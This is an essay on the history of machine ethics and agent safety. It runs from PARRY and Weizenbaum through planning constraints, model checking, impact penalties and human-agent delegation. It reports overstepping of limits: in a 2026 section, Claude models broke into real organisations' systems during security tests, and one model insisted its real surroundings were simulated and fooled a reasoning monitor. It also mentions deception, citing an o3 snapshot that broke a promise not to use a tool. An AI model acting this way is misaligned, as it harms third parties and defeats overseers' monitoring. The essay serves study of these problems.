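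To test the simulation, eight psychiatrists each interviewed one paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. They repeated this with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, in case computer experts were better than psychiatrists at telling the two apart.

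| Judges | Replies | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 | 35 |

Both groups did about as well as chance. But the samples were small, and the result for psychiatrists is compatible with a true success rate between about 36% and 66%. The judges also worked from transcripts and could not ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that their program would fail if expert judges did the interviewing, because its ability to process language was limited.

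Paranoia is also convenient to simulate because a judge can take evasive answers and sudden changes of subject as symptoms, when they would give most programs away. Weizenbaum made this point jokingly in 1974, suggesting that by the same standard a program that never answered could simulate an autistic patient. Passing the test shows that PARRY's output resembled a patient's under these conditions, but not that anything like the three variables operates in a patient, as Colby's theory required.

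### Tasks that computers ought not to do

Colby also saw a use for programs as therapists. In 1966 he and his colleagues wrote that, after further work, a therapy program could help hospitals that were short of therapists, since one time-shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. The human therapist would help to design and run the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. They thought such a program was feasible because a therapist "can be viewed as an information processor and decision maker" who follows rules about what to say. The astronomer Carl Sagan liked the idea, and in 1975 he imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, that would offer a session for a few dollars.

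Weizenbaum was appalled, because he had assumed that a therapist must share the patient's experience of a problem and come to understand it through empathy before being able to help. His book mainly argues that people differ from machines and that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. The second argument was unusual. Most critics of AI in the 1970s named things that computers would never manage, and a better program could refute each such claim. If Weizenbaum was right about therapy, a better program would not answer his objection.

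A therapy program might do exactly what its designers and patients wanted, stop when told to, and still be the wrong thing to build, so his claim is not about control in Wiener's sense either.

Powell criticises historians for presenting him as a lone heretic on this point, and cites the psychologist Richard Gregory, whose 1971 paper on intelligent machines went to the participants at Serbelloni. Gregory argued that whether to use a machine as a judge, for example, was a moral question that measuring outcomes could not settle. Weizenbaum, too, objected to the idea that whatever a judge knows can be told to a computer.

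The most hostile review came from John McCarthy. He attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that struggles over appointments at MIT lay behind the book. More substantively, he saw no reason to oppose a program that could cure people. No program of 1976 could practise psychiatry, but he thought that when one could, the public should discuss its costs and benefits instead of calling the idea "obscene", as Weizenbaum had called some other applications. McCarthy compared the pressure on computer science to the moral pressure on biologists in Darwin's time to fit their theories to religion. *Book-review complaint* (1977), a reader's letter to the magazine that printed a version of the review, called it "very unfortunate" that the editors had given McCarthy the book to review.

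Weizenbaum (1976) answered McCarthy point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy had misread his book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He believed that a machine would learn about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. McCarthy had also misread him as saying that researchers should give up on problems they had failed to solve in twenty years, which Weizenbaum denied.

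On therapy, Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. Surgeons who spend years treating patients as objects to cut and sew may come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would be led to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would be ruinous for human culture. This answers McCarthy's question about what objection there could be. But Weizenbaum had no evidence for his prediction about how patients would react, though researchers could in principle test it. McCarthy's method could also have taken the predicted harm into account if anyone had known how to measure it.

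Neither Weizenbaum nor Colby answered the other's best argument. Weizenbaum did not explain why a patient in an understaffed hospital, who may have to choose between a program and nothing, would be better off with nothing. Colby called the therapist an information processor, and so assumed that a helper can do without shared experience, which Weizenbaum disputed.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who worked with Stanford's AI researchers, gave Weizenbaum's conclusion a sounder basis than Weizenbaum had. Lederberg (1976) thought that much of Weizenbaum's book only repeated its author's personal faith, but he accepted its argument that compassion and judgement depend on knowledge that comes from a lifetime of being human, and "of having shared love". Machines were unlikely to have such a life and ought not to be given one, so some decisions should stay with people. He added that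 human leaders should have to meet the same standard. He also agreed with Weizenbaum that building a working model of something does not explain it, which counts against PARRY as a theory of paranoia.

But Lederberg denied that a mechanical view of people leads to treating them brutally. He argued that the worst tyrannies in history, including that of the Nazis, had been sure that a special vital force existed and that their own side had more of it. He was also less confident than Weizenbaum about which inventions were dangerous. Machines that understood speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, as Weizenbaum feared, but they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

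Weizenbaum ended his reply to McCarthy with the words "No wonder we talk past one another." In an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg had revised his review, partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy did not seem inclined to change his.

### Food, fighting and a norm

ELIZA and PARRY each imitated one person, but by the 1990s some researchers were simulating whole groups to learn how rules of conduct affect their members. In *Understanding the Functions of Norms in Social Groups through Simulation* (1995), Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, put 50 simple agents on a grid of 100 squares with 25 pieces of food. Agents lost strength by moving and fighting, and regained it by eating. Eating took time, so a hungry neighbour could attack an agent during its meal, and the stronger of the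 two got the food.

Conte and Castelfranchi compared three populations, which differed only in their rule about aggression:

- "Blind" agents attacked an eater however strong it was.
- "Strategic" agents attacked only those who were no stronger than themselves.
- "Normative" agents followed a rule of finders keepers. Some food counted as an agent's own, and the others did not attack an owner who was eating it.

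They measured the number of attacks, the average strength of the agents and how unequally strength was distributed. The normative population did best on all three. The strategic agents fought less than the blind ones because they avoided fights they would lose, but this didn't protect weak agents, who were still worth attacking. The norm protected owners regardless of their strength, which explains why it also reduced inequality.

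The result counts against the idea that norms are only self-interest, because the self-interested rule worked less well for the group in this simulation. It does not show that individuals benefit from following the norm. In a 1998 follow-up with Mario Paolucci, *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Conte and Castelfranchi mixed normative and strategic agents, and the strategic ones did better because they robbed owners who would not rob them. The normative agents recovered only when they told one another who the cheats were and stopped sparing them.

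These agents could not break their rule or assess whether it was fair. Conte and Castelfranchi used norms to explain how societies work, while other researchers used them as an engineering tool to keep order among software agents.

### Programs that cooperate with cooperators

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson asked whether it is rational for an individual to be moral. David Gauthier had argued in 1986 that it is, provided one keeps agreements only with people disposed to keep them too. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson turned such dispositions into short programs and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs could inspect each other's principles before choosing.

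Suppose that two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, and that a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector ignore what the other player is like. The conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson's own favourite, the reciprocal cooperator, does so only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, and it therefore exploits players who would cooperate anyway. If each program plays every program once, including a copy of itself, the scores are:

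| Program | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Gauthier was right that a disposition to cooperate can beat defection. But the winner is the reciprocal cooperator, which exploits unconditional cooperators, and it has a further advantage that the table does not show. In a large population with a share u of unconditional cooperators, d of unconditional defectors and c of conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator scores 3u + d + 3c on average and a defector scores 5u + d + c. The conditional cooperator does better only if c is greater than u. By cooperating with unconditional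 cooperators, it also helps to preserve the players that defectors exploit. A reciprocal cooperator in the same population would score 5u + d + 3c, which beats the defector whenever there are any conditional cooperators.

Danielson concluded that reciprocal cooperation is the more rational policy, but a tournament cannot settle whether it is also moral. Someone who thinks it wrong to exploit the trusting will say the experiment has shown that the more successful policy is not the virtuous one, while someone who follows Gauthier in deriving morality from rational self-interest may accept the same scores and revise the list of virtues instead.

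These simulations can show that a rule is precise enough to follow and reveal consequences that its defenders did not expect. The results are for the world the programmer built, and Danielson's ranking might change with other payoffs or with players who could hide their principles. The choice of what to measure is also a moral judgement. Conte and Castelfranchi counted strength and equality as good, but did not ask whether the food had gone to the right owners. MoralDM, a later program that simulated people's moral judgements, had a similar limitation, because a program can match the majority's view of a dilemma even when the majority is wrong.

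Later research on AI cooperation includes descendants of Danielson's programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes players that cooperate with an opponent if they can prove from its source code that it will cooperate with them. One of them, PrudentBot, also defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

### Artificial liars

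Danielson's players could not lie, because each could read the other's principles. Designers of software agents in the 1990s often assumed that their agents would be truthful. In *Artificial Liars* (2000), Castelfranchi argued that this assumption would not last, and that computers would necessarily deceive people and each other.

An agent deceives if it tries to make others believe something it does not believe itself. By this definition ELIZA deceived nobody, because it had no beliefs and was not trying to produce any. An agent that represents what others believe, and has goals that depend on what they do, already has most of what it needs to deceive. Castelfranchi expected such agents to have motives as well, because they would bargain and compete for owners whose interests conflicted. For example, a buyer's agent may save its owner money by telling a seller that the buyer's limit is 75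 when it is 100. An agent might also mislead its own user for the user's good, as doctors and parents sometimes do.

"Necessarily" is too strong. The buyer's agent could decline to answer, and a designer could forbid false statements and accept some worse bargains. Still, honesty puts an agent at a disadvantage where interests conflict, so owners have a reason to prefer agents that lie well. The argument is stronger for agents that learn, because they can become deceptive without anyone deciding to make them so if deception succeeds. The o3 snapshot that promised not to use a tool and then used it behaved this way.

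Castelfranchi had no measurements of how well machines could influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published some in June 2026 in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system may win an argument without deceiving anyone, because it has more relevant facts. But a listener who cannot check those facts will struggle to tell honest persuasion from deception, and an agent whose owner gains from a false belief can use the same skill to spread it.

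## Keeping an agent from doing harm while it obeys

An agent can harm its owner while obeying, by carrying out an order in a way the owner would have forbidden. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, spilled oil and lumps of tar in the traffic. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape.

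Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, had a practical reason to worry about harmful side effects. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a working softbot, or software agent, that treated a person's request as a hint and planned how to satisfy it. Asked to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU, it would find out which Mitchells worked there, look up an address and choose the commands. Its planner was sound, meaning that every plan it produced would achieve the goal if its assumptions held. But plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects, and a sound planner could still choose a harmful plan.

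Weld and Etzioni called their paper on the First Law "a call to arms". They wanted a credible and computationally tractable way to make agents obey Asimov's rule against harming people. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world, but the agent might then have to compare all possible plans to find the best. Proving in temporal logic that each action was harmless would also take too long. Designers could instead engineer a fast, reactive agent to be safe, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni settled for an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint. Such an agent cannot weigh a small harm against a large benefit.

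### Conditions that no order may break

The stronger of their two constraints is dont-disturb. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and let W₁ to Wₙ be the states after each of the n actions in its plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every way of filling in the variables in C:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

Suppose C is the condition that other people cannot read Gore's files. The constraint forbids the agent from making a protected file readable, but does not require it to protect a file that is already readable.

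Dont-disturb constraints are easy to combine because they never conflict, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. If a user instead required various conditions to be true at all times, those requirements might contradict one another, and no algorithm can detect every such contradiction.

The dont-disturb constraint overrides orders, just as Asimov's First Law overrides his Second. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. Weld and Etzioni reserved the constraint for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. Asimov's robot has to judge whether obeying would hurt someone, whereas this planner checks its actions against a condition that a person wrote. Its refusals are therefore easier to predict, but a badly written condition will block legitimate orders until somebody changes it.

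### Four repairs

For the softbot, Weld and Etzioni wrote a constraint under which everything that starts out as a file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on disk:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) or is-a-file(f)).

Suppose the planner now considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out the circumstances in which the effect would break it. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false, which breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

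| Repair | What the planner does | Result for paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Not available, because the file exists |
| Confront | Prevents the effect, if it occurs only in certain circumstances, by ruling those circumstances out | Not available, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Makes the other part of the constraint true, so that the effect does no harm | Copies the file to tape before deleting it |
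| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another way to the goal | Keeps the file and tries to free space elsewhere |

Confronting would work for a command such as renaming a file, which destroys another file only if that file already has the new name. The planner could add the subgoal that no file has that name.

If the planner chooses to evade, archiving paper.tex becomes an ordinary subgoal, and the planner looks for actions to achieve it. If there is no tape, it must refuse to delete the file, and if nothing else frees enough space, it cannot carry out the order.

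The check takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the number of elementary conditions in the constraint. Checking an action with four effects against a constraint with two conditions takes about eight comparisons. The check takes little computation because planners already had to detect when one step would undo the work of another, and Weld and Etzioni extended the same mechanism to conditions the user wanted to protect. They could not make as strong a claim about total planning time. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to explore, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and may never stop.

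### Cleaning up afterwards

Dont-disturb is too strict for conditions that an agent may break for a while. To search old mail, for example, a softbot may have to uncompress files, and its user will not mind if it compresses them again afterwards. The weaker constraint, restore(C), therefore applies only to the final state:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

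Weld and Etzioni ranked `restore` below direct orders. If the only way to carry out an order leaves one file uncompressed, they thought the agent should assume that the user cares more about the order than about restoring the file. A user who disagreed could protect the file's compressed state with `dont-disturb` instead.

To handle restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes. The cleaning may itself make a mess. Wiping a kitchen counter can drop crumbs on the floor, so the planner has to add a step to sweep them up or catch them as they fall. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it gives up on that goal and tries the next.

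This method can leave a mess that the agent could have avoided. Suppose two actions would each achieve the goal, but only one causes a mess that nothing can clean up. The planner may choose that action in the first phase, when it ignores tidiness, and the second phase does not reopen the choice. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated, which they explained by saying that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. The user still has to foresee any irreversible damage and protect against it with dont-disturb.

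### A world that stands still

These guarantees depend on the usual assumptions of 1990s planning research: the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. The programmer must also list every change that an action makes. The constraints therefore cannot prevent damage that an action's description omits, such as a pushed box knocking over a lamp.

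The definitions give odd results when other people make changes while the softbot is working. Dont-disturb protects only conditions that held when the softbot received its order, so the softbot can delete its own temporary files. But it also does not protect a new document that a colleague saves after the order. If the user decompresses a file during the task, restore requires the file to be compressed again at the end.

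The constraints also do not limit the use of resources. Weld and Etzioni proposed a third constraint, min-consume, to make an agent use as little as possible of a valuable resource. They had no efficient method for it, because finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan.

Weld and Etzioni were most doubtful about the second half of Asimov's First Law, the duty to prevent harm. A confirmation prompt such as "Do you really want to delete all your files?" already does a little of this. They suggested labeling each constraint with the agents whose actions it covers. A constraint marked "self" would work as before, one marked "Sam" would make the agent clean up after Sam and try to stop Sam's unsafe actions, and one marked "everyone" would cover all agents.

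They then gave three reasons to distrust the idea. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might put away things Sam is still using. Users would probably find such an agent extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

Etzioni and Weld admitted in July 1994 that their safety ideas were "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", although the softbot was fully working by then. In 2001 David Pynadath and Milind Tambe responded to the call to arms with agents that act under uncertainty and sometimes hand a decision to a person.

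### What Asimov's laws leave out

Clarke's analysis of Asimov's stories, published a few months before Weld and Etzioni's paper, was more pessimistic. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Many of his reasons concern engineering more than the wording of the laws.

In one story, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The chemical poisons the milk, but neither robot knowingly harms anyone. Weld and Etzioni's agents have the same weakness. If two softbots each find a file both on disk and on tape, one may delete the disk copy because there is a tape copy, while the other erases the tape because there is a disk copy. Each plan is safe if its agent acts alone, but together the two plans destroy the file.

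In another story, workers have to spend short, fairly harmless periods near radiation. Their robots keep "rescuing" them, so officials obtain robots without the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall. A planner that assumes only the agent changes the world cannot represent this case, because the harm comes from gravity.

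In the story that introduced the laws, a robot has a weak order to approach a danger and an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. Weld and Etzioni's strict ranking prevents this kind of deadlock because nothing in it varies in strength. Clarke also described a deadlock within a single law, in which a robot can save either of two people but not both. Dont-disturb avoids that one too, but only because it does not require an agent to intervene.

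Clarke was also concerned with the people who build and maintain robots. Whoever defines "human" for a robot decides whom the First Law protects, so somebody has to audit the definition. A robot's values may be scattered through its software, and a later generation that disagrees with them may find them hard to replace. Clarke extended the set to seven laws to cover what Asimov's stories took for granted. One addition forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot exempt from them. He thought that even this set would sometimes fail, and that the extra complexity would create new problems.

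Clarke's general conclusion goes beyond his evidence. Asimov wrote the stories so that the laws would run into trouble, so they are a good source of possible failures but a poor test of whether every set of rules must fail. Clarke's case is strongest against rules that use words like "harm" and "human", because a robot needs judgement to apply them. Weld and Etzioni avoided those words by specifying exact conditions to protect, but their method protects only what someone has thought to list.

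### Rovers that change their own plans

Weld and Etzioni checked a plan while the agent was building it, but an agent that learns may alter its plan later, when no programmer is watching. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory responded to their call for safe agents by proposing to verify a learning agent's plan before it starts work and again after every change.

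Her method is model checking, which automatically searches all the reachable states of a finite model to see whether a stated property always holds. If the property can fail, the checker produces a counterexample. Engineers had already used the technique on critical systems. In one case it uncovered an error that would have caused a device meant to protect buildings from earthquakes to make the shaking worse.

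Gordon wrote plans as finite-state automata so that they could be checked. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them depending on what the agent and its partners do. Unlike the softbot's plans, it has no last step, so it suits an agent that keeps responding to its surroundings.

Gordon's main example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so the team has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Gordon checked two properties:

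- The intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. This is an invariance property, which forbids a combination of actions.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. This is a response property, which requires one action to follow another.

Gordon's program checks the invariance property by visiting every joint state the team can reach and looking for the forbidden combination. It checks the response property by looking for a loop that the team could repeat forever after a delivery without the lander receiving anything. The original plans passed both checks. Gordon remarked that most readers could not have told this from the diagrams, even though the plans are tiny.

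Now suppose that the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. It does not need to check the property again, because deleting an action can only remove some of the action sequences the plan allows. If all of them satisfied the property before, the remaining ones still do. This holds even if the deletion cuts the path from a delivery to the required response, because the sequences that used that path disappear too. In the extreme case, however, the plan allows no actions at all and is safe only because it does nothing. Gordon noted that the learner has to check for this separately.

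Other changes are riskier:

| Change to a plan | Invariance, one shared plan | Response, one shared plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect an action to an existing transition, or to staying put | Preserved | May fail | May fail |
| Redirect an action along a new transition to another state | May fail | May fail | May fail |
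| Add a transition or widen its condition | May fail | May fail | May fail |

An agent that stays put does nothing that the old plan forbade, but it may wait forever without giving the required response. The last column matters for teams in which each agent learns independently. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it stays in its transmitting state where it used to move on to receiving. Gordon pointed out that the intermediary can then reach its delivering state while the lander is still in its transmitting state. In those states the intermediary can only deliver and the lander may transmit, a combination that the first property forbids, even though neither agent's plan looks wrong by itself.

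### Half a billion times faster

When a change might break a property, the agent must recheck its plan, possibly in an emergency. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. She tested them on randomly generated plans for three agents with up to 45 states each, or up to 45³ = 91,125 joint states.

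The largest speedup was for response properties when learning widens the condition on a transition in a shared plan. Her special algorithm rejects any new action that would itself call for a response, without searching the plan. If all the old actions on the transition were responses, it also requires the new ones to be responses, since the plan may have relied on the old ones. For the largest plans this took about six millionths of a second on average, almost half a billion times faster than a complete check, which took about 48 minutes.

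The algorithm was fast partly because it was overcautious. It never approved a change that broke the property, but 33% of its verdicts on the smaller plans and 50% on the larger ones were false alarms. Gordon argued that an agent could tolerate this because it could try many other changes in the time that one complete check would take. The comparison also exaggerates the algorithm's speed advantage, because the complete check found every violation, an average of more than 12,500 per plan. A version that stopped at the first would presumably have been much quicker on the faulty plans.

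Her more general algorithms produced smaller speedups. After an arbitrary change to one agent's plan, they rechecked invariance properties over 200 times faster than a check from scratch would, and response properties about eight times faster.

Gordon did not explain how an agent should use the counterexample from a failed check to repair its plan. Her method also can't handle plans with random elements, or deadlines such as "the lander must receive within ten minutes". It assumes that agents learn one small step at a time and take turns. She suggested that a property such as "Never delete a user's file" could stand in for part of Asimov's law, but left the general problem of translating the laws to future work. Her properties concern actions and not their results, so a check can establish that a rover never delivers at the wrong moment, but not that a delivery leaves the samples intact.

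### Checking why an agent acts

Engineers at NASA, which wanted spacecraft that could adapt far from Earth, were familiar with these difficulties. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons (2001), in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, reported a meeting held in December 2000. The participants agreed that a system that goes on learning after its release is much harder to verify than one that has finished learning. They discussed three options: to keep checking the system as it changes, to prove that learning cannot take it out of a safe region, or to certify a whole class of systems so that any result within the class is acceptable. Gordon's rechecking is an example of the first option, and her proof about deletions is a small-scale example of the second.

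The workshop participants were less hopeful about neural networks. For networks that finish learning before release, they thought the best methods were statistics and testing from the outside, neither of which gives a guarantee. They also doubted that anyone knew what to require. A spacecraft adapting to a broken part may be briefly unsafe, and they could not agree on whether that was acceptable in general.

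Other researchers applied model checking to the reasons for an agent's actions. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) described a checker for belief-desire-intention agents written in several programming languages. A user could check whether an agent would eventually believe something, or whether it had a certain goal and a plan for reaching it. In one test, an agent asks another to pick up an object, and the checker confirms that the first agent eventually believes the object has been picked up. This does not establish that the belief is true, so a careful user would also check that the second agent picked up the object.

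The examples were very small. For a single agent picking up a block, an unmodified checker took about seven minutes and visited 11,080 states, while the new one took four seconds and visited 11. Most of the time saved came from checking the agent's state only at the end of each reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues warned users not to rely on the new checker for properties that depend on what happens within a cycle. Dont-disturb might be such a property, since even a temporary violation breaks it. Researchers later used the same approach to prove that agents follow an ethical code.

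### Side effects without a list

Research on side effects revived after 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made them one of the topics of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Agents of this kind learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, and their designers cannot list every object that might break. The paper's suggestions included a general penalty for changing the world:

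score = reward − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much the agent cares about its impact.

Penalizing an agent's impact avoids the need for Weld and Etzioni's list of protected conditions, but it requires a way to measure impact. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed counting how many situations the agent's action had made harder to reach. Moving a vase scores low because the agent can move it back, but breaking it scores high because the agent can no longer reach any situation where the vase is intact.

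Krakovna and colleagues also had to choose what to compare the result with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In their example, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. The same problem arises with restore when the user opens a file, and Weld and Etzioni could ignore it only by assuming that nobody else acts. Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which removes the incentive to interfere but requires the agent to predict that outcome.

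A penalty can cover harms that nobody foresaw, unlike a list of dont-disturb constraints. But a large enough reward will outweigh any penalty, while no reward allows the agent to break a dont-disturb constraint. If λ, the penalty's weight, is very high, the agent does nothing useful. Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in small grid worlds, where a program can work out which situations remain reachable. This is much harder for an agent on the open internet.

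Methods for verifying learned systems have developed too. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program they used to prove properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had only 300 of the units that make such proofs difficult, while a large language model has far more. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues instead left the learned system unverified and placed a verified program, the shield, between it and the world to replace any action that would break a rule. The NASA workshop had suggested a similar "wrapper" for neural networks. A shield does not have to be rebuilt each time the agent learns something, but its designer still needs a model of how actions lead to harm.

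### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, language-model agents did harm while carrying out tasks people had given them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

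Anthropic described the main faults as recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This recklessness is very close to what Weld and Etzioni feared from their softbot. The testers' instructions also resembled the order to free disk space, since they stated the goal but not which systems were off limits.

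A list of forbidden targets would have helped some of these models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Stronger hints did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action against the agent's own picture of the world, so a constraint against harming real systems would not stop an agent that believes everything around it is simulated. Weld and Etzioni assumed complete and correct information, and did not consider an agent whose commitment to its task distorts what it believes.

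The mistaken belief does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The stronger hints that Anthropic added to the transcript made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but recognising this did not stop it from attacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions.

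Anthropic could not verify its models in Gordon's sense, because nobody has a finite model of everything they might do. It relied instead on tests and monitors, but its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

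In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, had no working way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. Weld and Etzioni's planner, by contrast, could always refuse an action and leave the order undone if no safe plan remained.

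## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

An agent given an order can carry it out, refuse it, or ask a person what to do. Researchers use the term "adjustable autonomy" for arrangements in which control over a decision passes between agent and person as the situation requires. The agent has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting someone for, and what to do if nobody answers.

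### Delegation or direct control

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, disagreed about how much people should delegate to software. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built agents that learned a user's interests or bargained on the user's behalf. One agent from her laboratory, Letizia, watched which web pages a person read and looked ahead for similar ones. Another, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. Maes argued that computers were becoming too complex, and their users too inexperienced, for people to do everything by hand. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the job to a mechanic.

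Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or too old. Shneiderman wanted people to be able to predict what a system would do, because they would not take responsibility for it otherwise. He thought talk of autonomous agents hid the fact that programmers or operators cause computer failures.

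Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. The person who had borrowed it to photograph their debate didn't know that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame because he hadn't explained the camera, and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might share the rest.

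Both made concessions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, so long as the user can still predict the result. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that people should be responsible for what their agents do. She also said that she worked on tasks where mistakes have minor consequences, such as suggesting the wrong web page. This left open the harder case of a useful agent whose mistakes have serious consequences, where Shneiderman's worry about predictability matters most. He pointed out that pilots and nuclear operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it, even when it could help them.

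### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the choice between acting and asking the user as a calculation. He tested this with a program called LookOut. For each email a person opened, LookOut estimated the probability p that the person would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on p, it would open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

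LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

expected utility = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if not).

Suppose the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| Option | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

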